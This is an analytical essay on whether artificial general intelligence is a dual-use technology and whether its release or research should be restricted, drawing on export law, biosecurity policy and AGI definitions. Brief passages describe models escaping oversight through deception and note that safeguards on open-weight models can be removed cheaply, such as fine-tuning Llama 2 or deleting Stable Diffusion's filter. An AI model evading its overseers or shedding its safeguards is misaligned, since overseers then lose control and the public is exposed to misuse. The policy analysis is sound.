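# Whether general machine intelligence is a dual-use capability requiring release restrictions

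## What dual-use, general machine intelligence and release mean

An AI system that can do most of what people can do could presumably also do the harmful things people do. The question is whether this makes general machine intelligence a dual-use capability, like a technique for altering pathogens or a part for a missile, and whether developers should therefore withhold such systems or governments should limit research towards them.

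Something is dual-use, roughly, if it can serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. General machine intelligence, more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that performs at human level or above across most cognitive tasks. Releasing a system means letting people outside the developer use it, and release comes in degrees. People disagree about each of these definitions, and it is easy to accept a label in one sense and then draw a conclusion that depends on another. For instance, when the United States applied export controls to general AI models in June 2026, it used a body of law concerned largely with goods that have both civil and military uses. Much of the worry about AI and pandemics comes from biology, where "dual-use" has a different meaning.

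Misuse is people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write code for breaking into a bank's computers. Loss of control is an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot correct, which could happen even if nobody intends harm.

### Four meanings of dual-use

In export law the contrast is between civil and military. Under EU Regulation 2021/821, as Digital Watch reported in *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* (2021), dual-use items are those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", software and technology included. Lasers are a good example, since factories cut steel with them and armies aim weapons with them. The American definition is close to the European one. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, describes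 a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, which the bureau runs.)

Under both the EU and American systems, whether an item needs export permission depends on the control list and the intended use. Neither system bans an item just because it has two uses. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *dual use export controls*, an EU exporter needs authorisation for items on a list, which officials amend from time to time. Unlisted items also need it if the buyer intends them for, say, chemical weapons. The American regulations cover purely civilian items too, so "dual-use" describes what export officials mostly worry about.

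In biology, the worry about dual use need not involve armies. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defined dual-use research as legitimate research whose results could serve good or harmful purposes. Because that definition covers a great deal of biology, the policy concentrated on dual-use research *of concern*, meaning life sciences research whose results someone could misapply, "with no, or only minor, modification", to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture or national security, among other things. The threat also had to be one that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood, which excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy added that its use of the term had no bearing on which regulations govern exports.

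The best-known example is the research in which scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between mammals. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) use this case to illustrate the dilemma that the same research can promise large benefits and pose large risks. They distinguish this dilemma from the civil-military one.

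They also discuss the widest sense of the term, in which a technology is dual-use if people can use it for good or ill. Their example is the kitchen knife, which is used in at least half of knife crimes. Yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. AGI is obviously dual-use in this sense, but so are cars and email, so we can't conclude from this whether to release it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose a more useful definition, which requires a "demonstrable potential for large-scale harm", whether through malice or negligence. This excludes knives, because the harm they do is small in scale, and it excludes harms that one can merely imagine. They illustrate this with the history of biological weapons. Before the First World War, armies poisoned wells and threw diseased corpses into besieged cities, but such attacks were rare and local. Research on anthrax, typhoid and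 botulinum toxin then showed that much larger attacks were possible, and states eventually responded with the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

The paper's criterion is better than its application. The paper argues that research on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, should count as dual-use research of concern, and it adapts to AI seven categories that American biosecurity advisers had drawn up for biology. Some of the harms it lists under those categories, such as help with cyberattacks, could plausibly reach the required scale. Others, such as toxic language or errors slipped into legal texts, are real, but in 2023 no one seems to have demonstrated large-scale harm from them. The paper denies that the label implies a prohibition. It calls for testing, publication of the test results, and an agreed division of responsibility among developers, deployers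 and users.

The fourth meaning makes the label depend on what a particular model can do. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained, widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy or to public health. It gave three kinds of dangerous capability as examples:

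- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across a wide range of targets
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Escape from human control differs from the weapons and cyberattacks in that list because it is a risk of loss of control rather than misuse: the model itself might evade oversight by the people running it. The difference matters for policy because the usual way to control a dual-use item is to keep it from people who would misuse it, which does not help if the model is dangerous no matter who has it.

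A model met the definition if someone could easily modify it to have the dangerous ability, even if it did not show that ability unmodified. It still met the definition if the developer supplied it with safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring intended to stop it from helping with harmful requests. A model did not have to be anywhere near human level overall to qualify.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, brought back a narrower capability test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The test concerns only cyber capabilities, and a model that meets it is a "covered frontier model". Under the order's text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security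 Agency decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. The order does not define the term, but it gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to do so.

A model that can find exploitable flaws in widely used software is dual-use under almost any of these definitions, if we set aside that the biology policy formally covers only the life sciences. A model that only writes fluent emails is dual-use in the way a kitchen knife is. It could help a fraudster, and whether enough small frauds add up to large-scale harm is debatable, but Executive Order 14110 was not about that kind of model.

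### Three standards of human-level performance

There is no agreed definition of AGI either, and the main candidates differ over which humans a system has to match, and at what.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses the labour market as its standard, and it requires systems to do better than people, not just match them, with considerable independence. The Charter does not specify which people the systems must outperform, such as the average worker in each job or the best one. Taken literally, "most economically valuable work" might also include plenty of physical labour.

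Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, divides AGI into levels instead of setting a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms all humans. "Competent" is the natural candidate for human-level, and it is a fairly demanding standard because the comparison is with people who have the relevant skill. The median skilled translator, for example, translates much better than the median adult. On this scale, the systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging" AGI.

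The framework grades systems on what they achieve, regardless of how they do it. Physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think the framework treats "narrow" and "general" as the only options. They prefer five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. This seems right as a description of actual systems, which are rarely clearly narrow or clearly general.

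*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper adapts tests that psychologists give to people, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities. It divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. A system that passes everything scores 100% and counts as AGI.

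On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the totals are a poor guide to AI today, but the spread of scores across abilities is still informative. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, a profile Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged". Their standard for human-level AI is what one educated person can typically do. They distinguish this from "economy-level" AI, which would be measured against the pooled expertise of all such people.

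These differences matter to the dual-use question. A well-educated adult typically doesn't know how to enhance a virus or break into a power grid, so a system that only just met the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues might have no dangerous capability, in the sense of a specific ability that would seriously help someone carry out a large-scale attack. A system that met OpenAI's definition would outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it would probably be good at virology and computer security, which are both economically valuable. Because real systems are jagged, a model may become dangerous in one field long before it counts as AGI under any definition.

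### A goal, a measurement and a product

A definition of AGI can play different roles in different arguments. In OpenAI's Charter, it describes a goal that the company hopes to achieve, though it acknowledges that the timeline is uncertain. In April 2026, however, OpenAI published new principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), shift attention from a future AGI towards more immediate questions, including who holds power.

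A score, by contrast, is a finding about one model on certain tests at a certain date. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind framework, argues that AGI has lacked this kind of empirical grounding and that this has hurt policymakers. Measurement can also weaken a claim about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines a strong claim that uses the well-educated adult as its standard, and finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail that standard, which requires matching the adult across the whole profile.

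A released product is what customers can use, normally a model together with its safeguards, and it may do less than the underlying model. It is distinct from both the goal of AGI and a measured ability. A company can pursue AGI for years without having anything to withhold, and it can measure a dangerous ability in a model that it never sells. Only the product, or the model inside it, can be released or held back, so addressing an objection to the goal requires limiting the work toward it.

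### Degrees of release

A developer that restricts a model's release holds back its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Degrees of release differ in who may use the model and in how much of the release the developer can reverse if something goes wrong.

| Degree of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still withdraw |
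|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and software | Everything: it can stop running the model or delete the weights |
| Testing | Government or outside evaluators, by agreement | The testers' access, though not what they have learned |
| Trusted partners | Chosen organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure | Each partner's access, separately |
| Public service | Anyone who can open an account | Single accounts, particular functions or the whole service |
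| Weights under contract | Organisations that run their own copy | Legal permission and future updates; getting the copy back depends on the holder |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Its own hosting and future versions, but no copy already downloaded |

A developer that keeps the weights on machines it controls can monitor outside users, limit what they do and cut them off. This arrangement is called structured access, and it covers testers, trusted partners and users of a public service. The developer can also tighten the safeguards after release, for instance when it discovers a way around them. However, cutting off users does not undo what they have already obtained. For example, closing an account does not delete working malware that the model has already written for the user.

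A developer loses all of these controls when it releases a model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. Stealing the weights gives a thief much the same freedom, so keeping a model internal is only as effective as the developer's security.

Staged release means widening access step by step as evidence about risk comes in. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary version in which, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government gets 30 days to examine a new model before the developer passes it to "other trusted partners". Stages let the developer stop or restrict access again if the evidence is bad. Developers can restrict access again at every stage up to and including a public service, but mostly can't once the weights are published, so publishing them is a much bigger step than opening a service to a few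 million more people.

### Restricting release and restricting research

A restriction on release governs who may use a finished model. A restriction on research governs whether anyone builds it, for example by denying funds or forbidding certain experiments or training runs. The two address different risks, though people worried about AGI sometimes treat the second as a stricter form of the first. Limits on access directly address misuse, because misuse requires a user. But a model that runs only on its developer's computers could still act against the developer's intentions, and a rule about release would come too late to prevent that. A halt to research, in turn, would do nothing about the misuse of models that people have already downloaded.

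Biology has had both kinds of restriction on the same line of work. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that after the H5N1 experiments, restrictions on publishing the results lasted only a few months and ended after the original article was revised. The freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017. Publication is also a sort of release, since it gives other people a method, and AI companies have thought about it that way. In its Charter, OpenAI expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much of its research it publishes.

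The United States has since restricted research further. In July 2026 the White House science office approved a replacement for the 2024 biology policy. ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, sets out the new policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. ASPR says the policy is not meant to impede researchers in conducting or publishing basic and applied research.

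According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), this ban exempts purely computational work, including software that designs novel biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent and the agent would fall under the definition of dangerous research. For AI in biology more generally, the White House has chosen to have an interagency group monitor developments.

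## Why general intelligence might count as dual-use, and whether the label fits

The argument that AGI is dual-use does not depend on facts about any particular model. It starts from the definition of AGI and an observation about what attacks involve:

1. An AGI performs at human level or above at most cognitive tasks.
2. Serious attacks, such as spreading a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, consist largely of cognitive tasks that people can do.
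3. So an AGI could carry out such attacks, or at least help someone to carry them out.
4. An AGI could also do an enormous amount of legitimate work.
5. So AGI is dual-use.

Few people dispute that an AGI could do legitimate work. People disagree about whether being good at most tasks makes a system able to help with attacks, and whether the dual-use label is informative enough to guide policy.

Researchers who consider general intelligence dual-use tend to state that view in a sentence or two. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage calls AI "definitionally dual use" because it is the ability to solve a very wide range of problems with software. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace AGI's dual-use nature to its "adaptability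 to perform virtually any cognitive task", and expect the same underlying systems to be used both to run an economy and to plan a war.

In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, write that AI may soon match or exceed people "in nearly all economically and militarily significant domains". A system that fits that description is almost dual-use by definition.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines AGI more weakly, as human-level ability "across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills", in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group. He argues that even before AGI, malicious actors could use advanced AI for mass destruction, through means ranging from chemical and biological weapons to cyberattacks. As an early sign, he points to OpenAI's o1, which in September 2024 became the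 first model to move from low to medium risk for such weapons on the company's own scale. He reasons that AI amounts to the ability to answer questions and achieve goals, so it benefits whoever sets them. He makes this point about superhuman AI, but it seems to apply to human-level AI to a lesser degree.

The argument above is only about misuse. Bengio lists loss of control as a separate threat, and warns that the threats may need different remedies and that a remedy for one could make another worse. An AI that escaped its developer's control might be very dangerous, but the danger would not come from its having two uses.

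### Skilled labour

In a stronger version of the argument, the most important thing AGI would supply is labour. Someone who wants to attack a power grid can already find a fair amount of relevant information, but finding people to help is harder. Few have the skills, most of those would refuse, and anyone the attacker approaches might go to the police. An AGI that followed orders would remove much of this difficulty.

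Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put the point to a US Senate subcommittee as a question. What would the government do if a leading lab announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones, "at the touch of a button"? He thought this could badly disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Bengio has a similar picture. Training such a system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but the developer can then run many copies in parallel, which would be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of workers. (The workers he has in mind are AI researchers, and his worry is that they would speed up AI itself.)

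Running copies costs money, however, so the comparison with a million programmers applies best to states, large companies and anyone who can get into their data centres. A lone criminal with one chatbot subscription, or with stolen model weights but nowhere to run them at scale, would have something closer to a handful of expert assistants. That is still more help than nearly all lone attackers have had, though a released product with effective safeguards might refuse to provide it.

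### From most tasks to a whole attack

An AI system that can do most cognitive tasks as well as experts can probably also do the tasks in an attack. This doesn't strictly follow, since the harmful tasks could all be among the exceptions, but that would be a strange coincidence. Fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both start with finding it, and someone planning to spread a disease reads much the same papers as someone planning to treat it. If an AGI lacked the harmful abilities, it would probably be because its developer had deliberately left them out or removed them, or because the standard for AGI was only that of a well-educated adult.

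A more serious problem is that an attack is a sequence of tasks, and a system that is good at each task may still fail to complete the sequence. Suppose, as an illustration, that a project has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, the project succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

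| Reliability of the 20 steps | Average per step | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 95% | 36% |
| All at 99% | 99% | 82% |
| 19 at 100%, one at 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 15 at 99%, five at 50% | 87% | 3% |

An average score is therefore a rather poor guide to whether a system can finish the project. A system that averages 95% across the steps could have any chance of success from zero to 36%, depending on how its failures are distributed. For a given average, the chance is highest when all the steps are equally reliable, which here gives 36%. Real systems have very uneven abilities, so one could easily have a high average across many tests and still be unable to do one of the steps at all.

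A small improvement in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the chance of finishing the project. Going from 95% to 99% per step more than doubles that chance, and going from 80% to 90% raises it from about 1% to about 12%. A system could thus look useless for long projects through several generations and then become useful fairly quickly. This gives some support to people who want to restrict systems before they have seen one complete an attack. But if a system always fails at one step, improving at the others makes no difference.

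The assumption of independence is clearly false in several ways, some of which raise the project's chance of success and some of which lower it. If the system can detect a failed step and retry it once, a 95% step becomes a 99.75% step, and the project succeeds about 95% of the time. Retrying is realistic for someone breaking into a copy of some software on their own computer, but much less so where a failure alerts the target. Failures may also cluster. A system that either understands the whole project or misunderstands all of it would fail far less often overall than one whose mistakes fall at random. Real projects can also go worse than tests suggest, because developers usually test a step with clean inputs, while in a real project it inherits small errors from earlier steps. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues about AI advice in military crises, Sarah Kreps worries that such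 errors could compound along a chain of decisions because people trust each output.

James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AGI will not let a state safely destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons, because an enormously long sequence of steps would have to go right in a single attempt that nobody could test beforehand. Yet he also expects AGI to make chemical and biological terrorism by individuals and small groups easier, and thinks this is probably its most worrying effect on national security. These views are compatible because a state gets one chance at a first strike, whereas a small group may be able to fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, and there may be many such groups. If ten groups each had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be more than 70%.

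### Physical work and tacit knowledge

Some steps in an attack are not purely cognitive. Mitre told the senators that an AGI might act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step to non-experts, but he added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. The last row of the table could describe a project in which the AI does the fifteen reliable steps as desk work and an inexperienced person does the five unreliable ones in a laboratory. Even if the AI became perfect at the desk work, the project would still succeed only about 3% of the time. Making the laboratory work easier would help more. If each of those five steps succeeded 90% of the time, the project's chance of success would rise to about 51%.

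Lalitha Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, regards the move from design to physical testing as a significant bottleneck for biological weapons. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so a chatbot's instructions are unlikely to be enough. She cites a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that AI tools for biology do not necessarily make it easier to move from the digital to the physical. But she suggests the bottleneck may not last, because biologists are trying to standardise and automate laboratory work, for good reasons such as safety and reproducibility, and their success could reduce the need for tacit skill.

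A working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty against those weapons, examined the same trend in chemistry. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and others in which AI chooses and runs the experiments. Combined with AI planning tools, these laboratories could in principle let someone design and make a complex molecule without handling the ingredients. The group found that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, though commercial platforms and modular equipment are lowering the barriers.

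The physical bottleneck is therefore a good reply to the claim that AGI by itself would let anyone obtain biological weapons, but that reply may become weaker, as much because of robotics as because of AI. However, a remote laboratory has staff, customer records and a log of submitted jobs, which give someone other than the AI developer a chance to stop an attack. Cyberattacks mostly have no physical stage, so the argument from human-level performance is strongest for them.

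This argument is about AGI, which companies still only hope to build. It is a reason to expect dangerous abilities to appear at some point as companies work toward AGI, but only testing can show whether a given model has them.

### A label that fits almost everything

The main objection is that AGI would be dual-use, but that this does not matter. Electricity, computers and education all serve good and terrible ends. Armies run on electricity, and a chemistry degree teaches some of what a poisoner would need to know. Yet we do not usually ask whether to withhold these things. Vaynman and Volpe compare AGI to electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy. If AI is dual-use by definition, as Brundage writes, then weak and strong systems are both dual-use, and the label cannot help anyone decide which to release.

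*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that a complete ban on military AI is unlikely to be feasible because AI, unlike landmines or missiles, has countless uses outside the military.

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that misuse depends much more on context than on the model. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. It is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model never sees. Developers could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

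They think biology is similar. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask general bioengineering questions, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain not to help. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help with disinformation, by summarising real news that someone else then presents misleadingly. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that trying to make a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer "that can't be used for bad things", and they want most defences to be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

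Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example because a model cannot detect whether the subject has consented. They added, however, that many developers refuse all nude images anyway, and that this is a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing all emails. This seems to me the most important concession in the essay, because it means that a model can prevent some misuse without detecting it, by refusing a whole category of requests. Whether it should do so depends on how much legitimate work falls within the category. Refusing to help make known pathogens more contagious would probably inconvenience few people, whereas refusing all of bioengineering would block a lot of legitimate work.

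Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied roughly that some precautions make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also think training models to refuse has some use.

The argument from context may also apply less well to AGI than to the chatbots of 2024. A model that writes one email has no information about the campaign the email belongs to. But the stronger version of the dual-use argument concerns delegating whole projects, and an AGI running an entire phishing operation would need access to the fake page as well as the email. An attacker could hide the purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and giving them to separate copies, but would then have to do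 more of the planning and assembly personally, losing some of the labour savings that made AGI attractive.

The argument from context also does not show that it doesn't matter who has access. If a model cannot tell a marketer from a fraudster, the developer might have reason to check its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a developer who can see an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of queries, can judge the user's purpose much more easily than a model can from a single request.

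### High and low AGI

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Antonio Max (2025) objects to the label on different grounds, arguing that dual-use frameworks are ill-suited to AGI because they conflate two kinds of system. As Max describes it, the idea of dual use came from export control and non-proliferation. It assumes that a technology has a legitimate main purpose and that its harmful applications are secondary. An AGI that a state built for its intelligence services would not fit this description, because its main purpose would be secrecy, resilience and national control.

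Max therefore distinguishes "low-AGI", meaning commercial systems that companies offer to the public, from "high-AGI", meaning systems that states build for defence, intelligence and national survival. The terms refer to the distinction in international relations between the low politics of trade and technical cooperation and the high politics of war and security, not to how capable the systems are. Companies building low-AGI answer to customers, regulators and public opinion and follow a schedule of product releases, while states building high-AGI work through a chain of command and respond to threats and missions. Max expects the designs to diverge too, with commercial systems built for breadth and state systems for predictable behaviour under tight control. He also predicts that governance will fragment, and that countries might agree on technical standards for commercial AI while secretly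 racing each other to build military AI.

This is a helpful reminder that a rule about release would not affect an AGI that a government never intended to release. But it is not a very convincing argument against dual-use frameworks, because the two categories are hard to keep apart in practice. Vaynman and Volpe mention that in November 2024 Anthropic announced it had put Claude, its commercial model, into a Top Secret environment to help the US nuclear security agency evaluate risks. Max also accepts that state programmes take techniques from commercial ones through recruitment, reverse-engineering and espionage. If so, what a company releases affects what foreign militaries can build, which is more or less the problem governments created dual-use controls to address.

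### Setting a threshold by severity and ease

One way to answer the complaint that the label covers everything is to call a system dual-use only if it could contribute to very severe harm and makes that harm much easier to cause. Grinbaum and Adomaitis set a threshold for severity by requiring demonstrable large-scale harm. Executive Order 14110 added a threshold for ease, since its example about weapons was a model that made them substantially easier for non-experts to obtain.

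Electricity contributes to almost every modern attack, but it gives the attacker no skill. A textbook provides some knowledge, but learning from it is slow and the reader must still do all the work. An AGI could supply the skill and much of the work to many people at once. AGI therefore differs from the things its defenders compare it to, and the labour version of the argument explains this difference better than the information version.

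Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept part of this. They want developers and outsiders to test models to get early warning of new offensive abilities. Their example is a system that could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, from studying the victim's social media profiles to covering its tracks. If some abilities deserve a warning, not all uses of a general technology are equally concerning.

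But a threshold of this kind applies to abilities, and AGI is neither necessary nor sufficient for having them. The OPCW's working group describes a widely cited study in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. That model could not hold a conversation or do most of what people do. (Sundaram notes debate about how useful the list would have been, because many toxins are already known and the model did not consider whether its molecules were stable.) Conversely, a system could count as AGI on an undemanding definition and still fall below the threshold. The threshold keeps the dual-use label from being trivial, but the label then applies to systems with particular abilities, not to AGI as such.

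According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, there is no multilateral consensus that advanced AI is a dual-use technology, although the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, the US executive order on AI and the EU AI Act all recognise risks of dual use.

### Prohibition by purpose

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons suggest another answer, because they also deal with extremely broad categories. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Many chemicals used in ordinary factories meet this definition. The convention counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include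 industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity.

This is the general-purpose criterion. The convention lists chemicals for verification, but an unlisted chemical can still be a weapon. Chlorine, the standard example, has many commercial uses, and both sides used it as a weapon in the First World War. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism, or otherwise deliberately to hurt or kill.

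*What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a 2000 fact sheet from the OPCW, explains that the definition of a chemical weapon had to be comprehensive because so many chemicals are dual-use, but also had to avoid unnecessarily hindering legitimate chemistry and economic development. The convention is much stricter about substances like sarin, which have virtually no peaceful use, and bans their production except for very limited purposes such as medical research.

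The Biological Weapons Convention follows the same pattern. Sundaram points out that both treaties therefore apply whether or not someone used AI. Developing a biological weapon violates the Convention even if an AGI helped. This is a good reason to think that a category can be useful in law even if it covers half of industry.

If governments adopted a similar rule for AGI, people could build, hold and supply one except for prohibited purposes. The rule would forbid a state from training a system to plan nerve gas attacks, and a terrorist group from using a general model to plan them. It would presumably also forbid a company from serving a customer it knew was making weapons, since the chemical convention already commits states never to assist anyone in a prohibited activity. The rule would add little to existing law on chemical and biological weapons, but it would add more on cyberattacks,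 which the treaties on those weapons do not cover.

It would not forbid anyone from building an AGI for medicine or science, or from offering one to the public. It would even permit some searches for ways to make chemical weapons, though the same search on the same software would be weapons development if an attacker ran it. The OPCW's working group recommends that the organisation itself explore AI tools for finding new ways to make known chemical weapons, especially from uncontrolled ingredients, so that inspectors learn what they could miss.

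The criterion would be harder to apply to AGI than to chemicals. It is workable for chemicals partly because inspectors can check whether the types and quantities fit a legitimate purpose. If they find far more of a toxic chemical than a factory could use, they have evidence of an illegitimate purpose, whatever the owner says. AGI has no obvious equivalent, because one copy of a general model is suitable for every purpose, and a data centre full of copies could be used for drug research or for planning a war. A model specially trained on weapons might be the closest equivalent to a suspicious type of chemical, but an attacker may not need one.

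Vaynman and Volpe think this difficulty sets AI apart from other dual-use technologies that states have managed to regulate. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. Verifying an agreement about AI would require inspecting algorithms, training data and how the systems are used, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Even then, civilian and military systems might look nearly identical. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control. The OPCW's working group proposes looking for signs of misuse in behaviour, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms or anonymous access for sensitive requests. Those signs are largely invisible when users run a private copy of the model rather than one that a company hosts for them.

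A purpose-based rule can also miss harms its drafters did not have in mind. In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) see the purpose criterion as a strength of the biological treaty, but argue that new technologies are outpacing the treaty's definition, which they say should cover damage to infrastructure and attacks that combine biology with computing. Loss of control is a much larger gap. If an AI acted against its developer's wishes, there might be no one with a purpose the rule prohibits.

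The treaties still leave room for controls on access. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, but OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives examples of measures that states can take to stop people diverting such chemicals, including reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls. These measures are compatible with very wide industrial use. The analogy therefore supports checks on who is using a general model and what for, at least where it could give serious help with an attack, but it does not support withholding the model from everyone. That would be more like the treatment of sarin, which has almost no legitimate uses.

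### Which meaning AGI satisfies

AGI would be dual-use in export law's sense of having both civil and military uses, since armies would want human-level planning and programming as much as companies would. It would also be dual-use in the loose sense that a kitchen knife is. It would fall outside the American biology policy. Whether it met the more demanding standard of Executive Order 14110 would depend on the system, but one that outperformed people at most economically valuable work very probably would.

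None of this implies that anyone should restrict AGI. To justify withholding a model because it is dual-use, one would have to show that it gives attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere, that withholding it would keep that help from them, and that this is worth what everyone else would lose. A case for limiting research needs other premises, about harms that occur before there is a model to release.

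## The case for restricting release

Most people who want to restrict the release of AI models would restrict only models above some level of dangerous capability. They usually accept the open release of weaker models. In a statement that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that open-weight models (models with published weights) are "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities.

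They think a developer should choose who may use a model above that level and should be especially reluctant to publish its weights. The argument is mostly about misuse. It relies on two facts about published weights and on the hope that defenders will use extra time well.

### Recall, safeguards and time

Nobody can recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Withholding a model is much easier to reverse, since a developer that was too cautious can publish the weights later. This asymmetry is a good reason to wait, but only if someone will learn something in the meantime that could inform the decision.

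People can also remove the safeguards from published weights. Doing this to Meta's Llama 2 through further training cost about $200 in server fees, according to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025). Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off the safety filter just by deleting a few lines of code, as Anderljung and Hazell note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023).

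*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that it no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer would have worked.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist removal, for instance by making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues consider this work promising but at an early stage.

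Supporters of restrictions hope that delaying release will give defenders time to repair software, prepare vaccines or learn to detect attacks. The delay is temporary because other developers catch up. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as cited by Özcan and colleagues. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

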